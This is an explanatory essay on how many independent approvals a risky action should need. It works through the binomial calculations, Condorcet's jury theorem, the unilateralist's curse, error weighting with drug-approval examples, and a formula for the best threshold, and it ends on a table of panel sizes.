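# How many independent approvals should a risky action need? Choosing a threshold between one actor and a majority

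## One approval, a majority or everyone: the rules and their two errors

Under a k-of-N rule, a group takes an action if at least k of its N judges approve it. The judges may be people, companies or governments. Each assesses the same action separately, and each may be wrong. The number k is the approval threshold. When k = 1, the one-of-N rule, any single judge who approves can make the action happen. When k = N, or unanimity, every judge must approve, so each holds a veto. Majority rule lies between these two and requires three approvals when there are five judges.

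Several fields have studied such rules, often with little reference to one another. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet asked how often a majority of voters would find the right answer. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), compared committees that need k approvals with decentralised "polyarchies", where a project proceeds as soon as any one member likes it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argued that when each member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if everyone in it means well. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applied Sah and Stiglitz's model to panels of language models that check facts and review code.

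Unlike most voting theory, these works assume that the judges want the same thing and disagree only about whether the action would bring it about. They also assume that this question has a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption of this kind of result. The calculations below do not apply when a dispute is really about whose interests should count.

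### Good actions, bad actions and fallible judges

Suppose an action has a true value, positive if it would make the world better and negative if it would make the world worse. Nobody observes this value. Each judge forms an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. The noise is the standard deviation of that error. A judge votes to approve if the estimate is above their personal bar.

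The running example has five judges considering an action worth either +1 or −1. Their errors in estimating its value are normally distributed with a standard deviation (noise) of 1. The mean error is zero, so no judge leans towards optimism or pessimism. The errors are independent, meaning that given the true value, knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's. Each judge has a personal bar of 0, so they approve any action they estimate to be better than doing nothing.

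A judge approves a bad action, worth −1, only if the judge's error exceeds +1, which happens with probability 0.159. A judge rejects a good action, worth +1, only if the error falls below −1, which is equally likely, so the judge approves it with probability 0.841. These are the approval rates, p_B for a bad action and p_G for a good one, and for many purposes they are all one needs to know about a judge. Only the ratio of value to noise matters, so the rates would be the same if the actions were worth +10 or −10 and the noise were 10.

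Psychologists analyse judgements of this sort with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s. An observer receives a noisy signal, compares it with a criterion and answers yes or no. The theory measures how far apart the signals from the two states of the world lie separately from where the observer sets the criterion, while a plain accuracy score combines the two. In the example, estimates of good actions centre on +1 and estimates of bad ones on −1, a distance of two noise units wherever a judge sets the personal bar. Moving the bar reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while better evidence can reduce both. A judge who lowers the bar to −1 approves 97.7% of good actions but also half of the bad ones. A judge who raises it to +1 approves only 2.3% of bad actions but rejects half of the good ones.

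The group as a whole can make the same two mistakes. A false go-ahead is acting when the action is harmful, and a missed benefit is not acting when the action is good. Statisticians often call such errors Type I and Type II, but which is which depends on the writer's starting presumption. Sah and Stiglitz call rejecting a good project the Type I error, while a reader trained on clinical trials may expect the reverse.

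Both rates are conditional on whether the action is actually good or bad. A false go-ahead rate of 18% means that the group would approve 18 of every 100 bad actions put to it. The share of approved actions that are bad also depends on how common bad actions are among the proposals. If nine in ten proposals were bad and the group approved nearly every good one, about 62% of the actions it approved would be bad.

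### What each threshold does

Given the approval rates and independent errors, the chance that at least k of N judges approve follows from the binomial formula, which Sah and Stiglitz use for their committees:

A(k, N, p) = sum over j from k to N of C(N, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of N. Setting p to p_B gives the false go-ahead rate. Setting p to p_G gives the chance that a good action goes ahead, and one minus that chance is the missed benefit rate.

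Under majority rule, a bad action passes if at least three of the five judges approve it. Exactly three judges can approve in ten combinations, each with probability 0.1587³ × 0.8413², for a total of 0.0283. Exactly four can approve in five combinations, for a total of 0.0027, and all five approve with probability 0.0001. The sum is 0.031, so a majority lets through about 3 bad actions in 100, compared with 16 for a judge deciding alone. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for every threshold.

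| Approvals needed, out of five | False go-ahead | Missed benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any judge can act) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The second column has the same numbers as the first in reverse order because good and bad actions in the example lie equally far from the bar. This symmetry would vanish if the judges were, say, better at spotting dangers than benefits. The direction of the trade-off holds more generally. Sah and Stiglitz show that, for judges with fixed approval rates, each extra approval that a committee of a given size requires makes it less likely to accept any project, good or bad. Raising k therefore affects the group's decisions in roughly the same way as raising the personal bar affects one judge's.

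In this example, though, the effect of adding an approval varies greatly from step to step. Requiring two approvals instead of one lowers the rate of false go-aheads by almost 40 percentage points and raises the rate of missed benefits by about a quarter of a point. Requiring five instead of four lowers false go-aheads by about a quarter of a point and raises missed benefits by almost 40 points. Someone who cares far more about catastrophe than about lost opportunities may still want the fifth approval.

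The table shows outcomes but not the effort of evaluating projects. If each level of a hierarchy must pass a project upwards before the top accepts it, the project needs everyone's approval, as in a unanimous committee. The hierarchy takes less effort, though, because higher levels never see projects that a lower level has rejected. A polyarchy accepts the same projects as a committee with k = 1, but it can stop evaluating a project at the first approval.

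### The unilateralist's curse

The one-of-N rule applies whenever several actors could each take an action alone, even if nobody chose the rule. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have imported rabbits and had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few of them "could do little harm", but their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it.

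Their model is the one set out above with k = 1. Each of N actors estimates the value of an initiative as its true value plus an independent error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is bad, a single actor wrongly goes ahead with probability p_B. All N hold back with probability (1 − p_B)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p_B)ᴺ

With a true value of −1 and noise of 1, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 15.9% for one actor, 29.2% for two and 49.9% for four. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four actors, but it does so only at five, when it reaches 57.8%. If the twenty nations in the geoengineering case judged a scheme this bad with this much noise, the chance that at least one would spray would be 96.8%.

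The curse comes from selection. The actor who goes ahead is whoever made the largest optimistic error, and that error is, on average, larger in a larger group. The curse does not depend on selfishness or wishful thinking, since every actor in the model serves the common good and the errors average out to zero. Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders estimate an object's worth independently, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

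Good initiatives suffer no comparable harm. An endnote in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper behind the article, explains that one mistaken actor is enough to bring about a bad initiative, while a good one fails only if every actor is mistaken. This is why the first row of the table shows 0.01%. Another endnote proves that the chance of a wrongful go-ahead rises towards certainty as actors join, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is worse than that limit. Pessimism among the actors only delays this rise. The probability keeps growing with N as long as an occasional mistake can still be large enough, although for some group sizes the pessimism and the curse may roughly cancel out.

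How worrying the curse is depends on how bad the initiative is compared with the noise. Among five actors with noise 1, an initiative worth −0.5 goes ahead 84.2% of the time and one worth −2 only 10.9% of the time. If people can tell disasters from mild harms, the curse therefore lets through mostly mild harms. But when an action is new and its effects uncertain, the noise may well grow along with the stakes, and a value of −20 judged with noise 20 is as easy to misjudge as −1 judged with noise 1.

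A veto creates the opposite problem, because any one member can block a good action. Bostrom and colleagues extend the curse to such cases, as when a treaty takes effect only after all its signatories have ratified it, or when a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council blocks a resolution. They grant that some Security Council vetoes reflect national interest, so that example fits the model imperfectly. The mathematics is the same with the sign changed. In the table, five judges who each hold a veto block a good action 57.8% of the time, as often as five agents who can each act alone carry out a bad one. For both cases, they propose a norm of deferring to the group, which they call the principle of conformity.

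### Condorcet's theorem

The same five fallible judges do far better when a majority decides, and Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states the theorem for a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct and neither more likely at the outset. An odd number of voters choose independently, each has the same probability p of being right, and the simple majority decides. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, that chance falls towards zero, and at exactly one half, group size makes no difference. With p = 0.8, a majority of thirteen voters is right more than 99% of the time.

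The theorem is about counting votes, though Bostrom and colleagues describe it a little differently, as the claim that the average estimate of a competent group tends towards the truth. Averages do behave that way if errors are independent and unbiased. But a vote records only whether an estimate fell above or below the bar, and the theorem holds even though the group never learns how confident anyone was.

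Each judge here has two approval rates instead of a single accuracy, so "better than even" has to hold for both kinds of action. For a majority to become reliable on both, judges must approve good actions more than half the time and bad actions less than half the time. A judge who is right more than half the time overall may still fail this condition. Suppose the judges in the example all lowered their bars to −1.5. Each would approve 99.4% of good actions and 69.1% of bad ones, and with equal numbers of good and bad proposals each would still be right about 65% of the time. But a majority of five would approve 82.5% of bad actions, which is worse than one judge deciding alone, and a larger panel would do worse still.

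The theorem's other important condition is independence. The judges' votes will still agree more often than chance, because they are all responding to the same true value, but their errors must not share a cause. If one misleading report has persuaded all five judges, they are closer to a single judge than to five.

The theorem also treats the two errors as equally bad. It measures success by the share of correct decisions, which a wrong approval lowers as much as a missed benefit does. This may be reasonable for a jury in the abstract, but it is a substantial assumption for an action that might be catastrophic. For such an action, Condorcet's result alone gives no reason to prefer a majority to a stricter threshold.

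### Highest, middle and lowest estimates

Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the "obverse" of Condorcet's jury theorem. Ranking the judges' estimates from highest to lowest makes the link exact. If all the judges share the same bar for approval, at least k of them approve exactly when the k-th highest estimate clears it. The deciding estimate is therefore the highest when k = 1, the median under majority rule, and the lowest under unanimity. Li and Hai write their acceptance formula in this form. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) treats jury voting the same way and describes unanimity as a rule that puts all the informational weight on the lower tail of the judges' signals.

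When five judges assess an action worth −1, their highest estimate averages about +0.16, so the most optimistic judge will typically think the action is slightly beneficial. The second-highest estimate averages −0.50 and the median −1. The highest estimate is misleading because it is an extreme, while the median stays close to the true value because high and low errors tend to offset one another. Adding judges raises the highest estimate further and brings the median closer to −1. The false go-ahead rates for groups of different sizes reflect both effects.

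| Number of judges | One approval needed | Two approvals needed | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 18.1% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 70.2% | 30.8% | 1.5% |

Under majority rule, adding judges lowers the missed benefit rate and the false go-ahead rate equally, since the two are equal in this example. In the model, this is the only way to reduce both errors without better judges. Grofman and colleagues similarly report that in criminal trials decided by majority, twelve jurors convict fewer innocent people and acquit fewer guilty ones than six do, provided jurors are more often right than wrong.

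The middle column is the one institutions are most likely to overlook. Requiring two approvals is a strong protection in a group of three, where two is a majority, but it weakens as the group grows because each new judge could cast the second mistaken vote. Sah and Stiglitz prove that adding a member while keeping k fixed always makes acceptance more likely. If an organisation lets any two of its five authorised reviewers release a dangerous piece of research, and later authorises five more on the same terms, its false go-ahead rate rises from 18.1% to 48.7% when all ten look at the case.

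## Estimating the prior, the cost of each error and the judges' accuracy

To calculate a threshold, an organisation needs to estimate what share of proposals are harmful, how much worse it is to carry out a harmful proposal than to block a good one, and the judges' approval rates, which the running example assumed. Whether an extra approval is worth the good actions it blocks depends on all three.

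### The error weight

Over many proposals, the average loss under a rule is

prior × false go-ahead rate × cost of a false go-ahead + (1 − prior) × missed benefit rate × cost of a missed benefit

Li and Hai divide this sum by (1 − prior) × cost of a missed benefit. That rescales the loss of every rule equally, so the ranking of the rules stays the same. The result is

loss = missed benefit rate + κ × false go-ahead rate

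κ = [prior / (1 − prior)] × [cost of a false go-ahead / cost of a missed benefit]

The error weight is κ. A group that never acts has a loss of 1, because it misses every good action and makes no false go-aheads. A group that always acts has a loss of κ, so a group with no judges to consult should not act if κ is above 1.

The prior and the costs can offset each other. If good and harmful actions are equally common and a false go-ahead costs 20 times as much as a missed benefit, κ is 20. If only 10% of actions are harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 9, and a cost ratio of 180 again gives κ = 20. The best threshold is the same in both cases, so two people who disagree about both the prior and the cost ratio may still agree on the rule.

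*Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) reviews several independently developed methods for designing clinical trials that use a weighted sum of this kind. Some of their weights include only the costs, some only the prior odds and some both, so anyone borrowing a weight has to check what it includes. With a 10% chance of harm, using the cost ratio of 180 as κ would make the weight on false go-aheads nine times too large.

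### The prior

The prior is the share of harmful actions among the proposals that the judges will see. Li and Hai recommend estimating it from adjudicated past cases or from a model of how common harmful cases are. Either way, the estimate has to account for any screening before proposals reach the judges. Suppose 10% of an institute's proposals are harmful, but a safety office removes the obvious hazards, so only 2% of the proposals that reach the panel are harmful. With a cost ratio of 180, this screening lowers κ from 20 to 3.7.

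The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a prior as "pre-study information" in draft guidance on trials that use priors, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses this framing, although many people distrust priors as personal opinion. A panel's prior should likewise rest on what people knew before the judges looked at the proposal, because evidence that enters both the prior and the votes is counted twice.

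Past cases can mislead as well. Outcomes are usually known only for actions that went ahead, so the record contains the harmful actions that a panel approved and few of the good ones that it blocked. An organisation can correct for some of this by following up rejected proposals that someone else later carried out.

### Putting both costs in one unit

Drug approval offers a worked example. A false go-ahead there means approving an ineffective drug with side effects, and a missed benefit means rejecting an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, priced both with data from a national study of disease. They measured the severity of a disease as

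(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Each year lived with a disability gets a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how bad the condition is; terminal cancer without medication, for example, gets 0.519. Pancreatic cancer has a weight of 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the adverse effects of medical treatment 0.07. With an even prior, κ is therefore about 0.1 for a pancreatic cancer drug (0.07/0.71) and 1.4 for a prostate cancer drug (0.07/0.05).

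The FDA's usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best rate would be 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. Although κ is close to 1 for prostate cancer, the rate is low because the trials in their model are large enough to keep both errors rare. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal under the same title.

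The best false approval rate is sensitive to the prior. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% rather than 50%, the best rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Much of that rise occurs because the model also optimises the size of the trial, which shrinks by about a third. With the original trial size, the same formulas give about 33%.

The ratios also depend on the unit of harm. The severity formula counts a death the same as one year lived in the worst possible health, so counting all the years of life lost would change the ratios. Montazerhodjat and Lo also set the harm of a missed benefit equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if an effective drug would remove all of it. For a drug that helps only a little, this overstates the harm of rejecting it and makes κ too small.

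If both costs are proportional to the number of patients, that number cancels out of the ratio. It would not cancel for a laboratory experiment that might help patients with one rare disease but might also start a pandemic, so the cost ratio there has to include the difference in size between the two populations.

Where no common unit seems credible, a group can estimate the ratio directly by asking how many good actions of this kind would be worth giving up to prevent one harmful one. It can also check its answer against an existing rule by working out what ratio would make that rule the best one. By Grieve's formula, the conventional trial design, with 2.5% false approvals and 20% missed benefits, is optimal at even odds only if a false approval is about 4.8 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. A committee can do the same calculation for its current threshold and ask whether its members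 accept the implied ratio.

The costs should be those to everyone affected, which may differ from the costs to the people deciding. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the Foundation for Economic Education, argues that officials answer publicly for harmful drugs they approved, while the people who die for want of a rejected drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". This is a reason to expect officials to overweight false go-aheads, but the piece doesn't measure by how much. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients' representatives estimate the two costs while the FDA keeps the decision.

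### Delay, reversibility and keeping options open

κ depends on whether a rejected proposal can be made again later and whether a harmful action can be undone. Either can change κ by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose a good action would bring a benefit of 1 unit a year for 20 years, a harmful one would do 400 units of damage, and the two are equally likely. If rejection is final, rejecting a good action loses 20 units of benefit, so κ is 400/20 = 20. If the panel will reconsider in a year, rejecting it loses only one year's benefit, or 1 unit, so κ is 400/1 = 400.

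Now suppose that people would notice the harm and reverse it 95% of the time, at a cost of 10 units, and would fail the other 5%. The expected cost of a false go-ahead is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 400 = 29.5. About two thirds of that comes from the 5% chance that reversal fails, so a claim that the action can always be undone is worth checking carefully.

| Values of κ at even prior odds | Rejection is final | Rejection delays by a year |
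|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent | 20 | 400 |
| Harm is usually reversible | 1.5 | 29.5 |

Bostrom and colleagues point out that reversible mistakes still have costs. Someone has to pay to undo them, the damage may occur before anyone notices, and people who disagree may fall into a costly "tug-o-war" of doing and undoing. The 10 units in the example stand for costs of this kind.

The right-hand column contains the main argument for preserving options. Waiting before an irreversible action keeps both choices open until people know more, an advantage economists call option value. Suppose the action above has a 4% chance of being harmful. Acting now has an expected value of 0.96 × 20 − 0.04 × 400 = 3.2, so it is better than never acting. But if a year's study would settle the question, waiting has an expected value of 0.96 × 19 ≈ 18.2. The value of κ is 0.83 when the alternative is never acting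 and 16.7 when the alternative is waiting a year.

The argument depends on the study taking place and the proposal returning. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. A pause like this one, with a purpose and an end, can count as a delay. A panel that says "not yet" every year with no plan to learn anything should count the benefit as lost for good.

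A temporary delay also does harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo count each patient added to each arm of a trial as 0.004% of the harm of rejecting an effective drug, because recruiting more patients keeps the drug from everyone else for longer. Their pancreatic cancer trial has 1,027 patients in each arm, so the delay does about 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug. Repeated review also gives a harmful proposal more chances to pass. If five judges decide by majority and make fresh, independent errors each time, a harmful proposal that returns every year has about a 27% chance of passing at least once in ten years, compared with 3.1% in a single review.

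*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues against Bostrom and colleagues that caution has done more harm than good, and quotes their admission that history does not clearly favour their principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the successes may have been fewer but larger than the failures. If so, the history is a reason to allow for occasional very large gains when estimating the loss from a missed benefit, but it is little evidence of how often unpopular actions turn out well.

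### Two approval rates instead of one accuracy figure

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's p_G against their p_B, with one point for each personal bar the judge might use. If the judge cannot tell good actions from bad ones, the curve follows the diagonal. Better evidence bends it towards the top left corner, where the judge approves every good action and no bad one.

The table gives three points on the curve of a judge from the running example. The last column is the loss if that judge decided alone.

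| Personal bar | p_B | p_G | Correct if half are bad | Correct if 10% are bad | Loss at κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 93.0% | 10.0 |
| 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 3.3 |
| +1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 54.8% | 0.96 |

If half the proposals are bad, the lenient judge and the strict one are both right 73.9% of the time, but the lenient judge's loss is ten times larger. If 10% are bad, the judge with the largest loss is right most often, and someone who approved every proposal without reading it would be right 90% of the time.

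Points with the same loss lie on a straight line with slope κ, so the best bar is at the point where the curve has that slope. Grieve credits the statisticians Savage and Lindley with showing that such lines must be straight and parallel. For κ = 20, the best bar for a single judge is about 1.5, which lowers the loss to 0.82.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) use the same curve in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* to criticise applications of Condorcet's theorem to animal groups. An animal may flee when there is no predator or stay when there is one, and these mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Using a single accuracy figure means assuming that the animal is equally good at avoiding both, which is true at only one point on the curve.

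To estimate the two rates, an organisation needs past cases already known to be good or bad, and judges who do not know how each case turned out. Each judge votes on every case. The share of bad cases a judge approves estimates p_B, and the share of good cases the judge approves estimates p_G. Li and Hai use half of their cases to estimate the rates and the other half to check the resulting threshold.

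An organisation with too few bad cases in its records can create some. Li and Hai planted an arithmetic error in half of their 400 mathematical solutions, and altered 157 of 357 computer programs so that they failed an official test. The organisation then knows which cases are bad, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

Bad cases are usually scarce, so estimates of p_B tend to be rough. If a judge approves 3 of 20 bad cases, the estimate is 15%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. A majority of five judges would pass 0.03% of bad actions if all five had approval rates at the bottom of that interval, and 28% if all five were at the top. Pooling votes from several judges narrows the interval if they are similarly skilled and do not all make their mistakes on the same cases.

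The rates also depend on how high a bar for approval the judges set during the test. Marshall and colleagues criticise an earlier exact solution by the economists Ben-Yashar and Nitzan for treating approval rates as unaffected by priors and error costs. Judges who are told that a wrong approval would be catastrophic will probably approve fewer good actions as well as fewer bad ones, so the test should use the instructions that judges will have in practice. If judges also rate each action on a scale, the organisation can trace the whole curve of how the rates change with the bar.

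### When the feared event has never happened

There may be no past cases of the worst outcomes. A clean record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it looks. If 50 comparable actions have gone ahead without disaster, the chance of disaster per action could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. With a cost ratio of 1,000, κ could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 62.

Near misses can help if they let people study each step towards a disaster separately. Suppose a laboratory has had 12 leaks in 400 operations, and a filter stopped the leaked material every time. Twelve successes are consistent with a filter that fails 22% of the time, so the chance of a release could be as high as 0.03 × 0.22, or about 0.7% per operation. That is barely lower than the upper bound of 0.75% from the 400 operations without a release. But if the laboratory tests the filter 300 times and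 it fails 3 times, the estimate becomes 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.03%. This assumes that the filter works as well in a real leak as in a test, but a fire that causes a leak might also damage the filter.

Proxy cases are past actions that resemble the proposed one and have known results. For the release of a gene drive, a technique that spreads an altered gene through a wild population, the proxies might be deliberate introductions of foreign species, such as Austin's rabbits, or releases of genetically modified crops. The two groups would probably suggest very different priors. Reporting only one group's rate would hide the most important uncertainty, so it is better to report both.

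If the organisation has no proxies either, it can ask people for ranges. It should ask separately for the chance of harm and for each cost, since people asked for κ directly would have to multiply in their heads. Each person should give a low, a middle and a high value before seeing anyone else's. Questions with known answers can show whose ranges are too narrow. Ideally, these people are not the judges who will vote, because otherwise the same opinions enter the calculation twice.

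### Reporting a range for κ

These methods rarely justify a single value of κ. Suppose the best guess is a 10% chance of harm and a cost ratio of 180, which gives κ = 20. If the chance of harm could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the cost ratio anywhere from 60 to 540, then κ could be as low as 3.2 or as high as 135. The table shows the loss for the five judges of the running example at κ = 3.2, 20 and 135.

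| Approvals needed, out of five | κ = 3.2 | κ = 20 | κ = 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Four approvals give the lowest loss at the best guess and at the high end, but a majority is better at the low end. The loss under each threshold is a straight line in κ, so the lines for any two thresholds cross at one value. Li and Hai use this crossing point to find where the best choice changes. It equals the difference between the two thresholds' missed benefit rates divided by the difference between their false go-ahead rates. For three and four approvals it is 0.150 / 0.0283, or about 5.3.

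Four approvals are best for every κ in the range above 5.3. Below 5.3, a majority would be better by at most 0.06, but choosing a majority when κ is 135 would be worse by 3.67. Someone who is unsure about κ therefore has good reason to choose four. This comparison is worth repeating with low and high values of p_G and p_B.

Some conclusions hold across the whole plausible range of costs, so the exact values matter little. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), the recommended error rate for drug trials depends on society tolerating a moderate share of ineffective approvals, but not on the exact ratio of the two errors' costs. Regulators have begun to accept this kind of reasoning. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance lets sponsors depart from a fixed false positive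 rate in specific, agreed contexts if they justify the design across a comprehensive set of scenarios.

If the organisation must settle on one number, it should average the cost ratios before calculating κ, because the middle ratio will usually be too low. If ratios of 60, 180 and 540 are equally likely, for example, their average is 260. With a 10% chance of harm, this gives κ = 29, whereas the middle ratio of 180 gives κ = 20.

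## Calculating the best threshold

An organisation that has estimates of κ, p_G and p_B can find its best threshold by calculating the loss for every k and choosing the k with the lowest loss. A formula gives the same answer in one step and makes it easier to see how much each input matters. It applies when judges err independently, have the same approval rates, and keep the same personal standard for approving whatever threshold the group adopts.

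### How strong the evidence from a vote is

Suppose s of the N judges approve an action and the other N − s reject it. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of such a vote if the action is good, divided by the probability of the same vote if the action is bad. Each approval multiplies the ratio by p_G/p_B, and each rejection multiplies it by (1 − p_G)/(1 − p_B), so

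Λ(s) = (p_G / p_B)ˢ × ((1 − p_G) / (1 − p_B))ᴺ⁻ˢ

In the running example, an approval multiplies the ratio Λ by 0.841/0.159, or about 5.3, and a rejection divides it by the same amount, so one rejection cancels one approval. If four judges approve and one rejects, three approvals remain, and Λ is 5.3³, or about 149. This vote is about 149 times as likely for a good action as for a bad one.

In the loss formula, acting on s approvals adds κ × P(s approvals | bad) to the loss, while holding back adds P(s approvals | good). Acting is at least as good as holding back when the second quantity is as large as the first, which means

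Λ(s) ≥ κ

This calculation combines Bayes' theorem with costs. In the earlier case, with a 10% prior and a cost ratio of 180 (κ = 20), the odds of harm before the vote are 1 to 9. Four approvals and one rejection divide those odds by 149, which leaves a chance of harm of about 0.07%. At this cost ratio, acting is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 1 in 181, or about 0.55%, so the group should go ahead. If only three judges approve, the chance of harm is still about 2%, and the group should hold back.

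Li and Hai reach the same condition by comparing neighbouring thresholds. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the group's decision only when exactly k judges approve. Raising it is an improvement if the bad actions among those cases are frequent and harmful enough to outweigh the good ones.

### Solving for k

As long as judges approve good actions more often than bad ones, each further approval raises Λ. There is then a single point at which Λ reaches κ, and the group should act on any vote at or beyond it. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for s gives the threshold:

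k = { ln κ + N × ln[(1 − p_B) / (1 − p_G)] } / D, rounded up to a whole number

D = ln[ p_G(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_G)) ]

D measures how much the evidence changes when one judge switches from rejecting to approving. If judges are equally good at recognising good and bad actions, so that p_G = p and p_B = 1 − p, the formula becomes

k = N/2 + ln κ / (2 ln[p / (1 − p)]), rounded up

With five judges, p = 0.841 and κ = 20, the formula gives 2.5 + 0.9 = 3.4, which rounds up to a best threshold of four approvals. Comparing the losses for all the possible rules gives the same threshold.

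| Rule | Loss at κ = 20 |
|---|---|
| Always act | 20 |
| 1 approval | 11.57 |
| 2 approvals | 3.62 |
| 3 approvals (majority) | 0.65 |
| 4 approvals | 0.24 |
| 5 approvals (unanimity) | 0.58 |
| Never act | 1 |

For a group of five judges that cares this much about false go-aheads, requiring only one or two approvals is worse than never taking this kind of action.

The five thresholds have an average loss of 3.33, the same as one judge deciding alone. Li and Hai prove that the two are always equal. If s of the five judges approve, the action passes exactly s of the five thresholds, so picking a threshold at random gives the same chance of acting as picking a judge at random. The best threshold can therefore never do worse than a single judge from the same panel, but a badly chosen one can do much worse.

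By varying κ and keeping the judges the same, an organisation can work out a band for each threshold.

| κ | Best rule for the five judges |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00024 | Act without asking |
| 0.00024 to 0.0067 (1/149) | 1 approval |
| 0.0067 to 0.19 | 2 approvals |
| 0.19 to 5.3 | 3 approvals (majority) |
| 5.3 to 149 | 4 approvals |
| 149 to about 4,190 | 5 approvals (unanimity) |
| Above about 4,190 | Never act |

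The one-of-five rule is best only when a missed benefit matters at least 149 times as much as a false go-ahead, after allowing for the prior. This may be true of the search for earthquake survivors, where any rescuer who hears a voice should start digging.

The standard formulas leave out the case in the last row. Li and Hai consider thresholds from 1 to N, and Sah and Stiglitz assume that at least one threshold makes the committee worth having. But the formula can give a k larger than N, which means that even unanimous approval isn't enough evidence to justify the action. In the example, with five judges who are each wrong 16% of the time and 10% of proposals harmful, this happens once a false go-ahead is about 38,000 times as bad as a missed benefit. A larger panel could provide enough evidence. At κ = 10,000, a panel of nine should act on eight approvals, provided the judges' errors are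 still independent.

The bands are wide because each extra approval multiplies the tolerable κ by about 28. Turning one rejection into an approval removes a factor of 5.3 against the action and adds a factor of 5.3 in its favor. As a result, the rough estimates of κ described earlier, from 3.2 to 135, left only two possible thresholds.

### How the best threshold changes with the judges

The width of the bands depends on how accurate the judges are. The next table keeps κ at 20 and the panel at five judges, and varies only the noise in their estimates.

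| Noise | p_G | p_B | Best k | Loss | Factor in κ per extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 3 | 0.002 | about 1,850 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 4 | 0.24 | 28 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 5 | 0.90 | 5 |

An action needs fewer approvals when the judges are better. When noise is 0.5, a bare majority of three approvals is already over 40 times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, and requiring a fourth would mostly block good actions. When noise is 2, even requiring unanimity is barely better than never acting, and it is no better once κ passes 57. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, for judges with equal error rates, the best threshold moves towards a majority as the judges improve, falling if κ is greater than 1 and rising if κ is less than 1.

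Accurate judges also make the choice of threshold less sensitive to κ. For κ between 3.2 and 135, the best threshold with noise of 0.5 is three or four. With noise of 2, the best threshold is four at the low end of that range, and at the high end it is best never to act. An organisation that cannot agree on how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore get further by improving its judges than by continuing to argue.

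Improving only one kind of accuracy can raise or lower the best threshold, depending on which kind improves. If the judges in the running example become better at recognising bad actions, and p_B falls from 15.9% to 5%, three approvals become enough at κ = 20, because each approval is stronger evidence that the action is good. If they instead become better at recognising good actions, and p_G rises from 84.1% to 99%, the best threshold rises to five. Judges who approve 99% of good actions rarely reject one by mistake, so a single rejection is strong evidence that the action is bad, and requiring unanimity blocks only about 5% of good actions.

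The number of judges matters in a different way.

| Judges | Best k at κ = 20 | Share of the panel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 9 | 6 | 67% | 0.06 |
| 21 | 12 | 57% | 0.001 |

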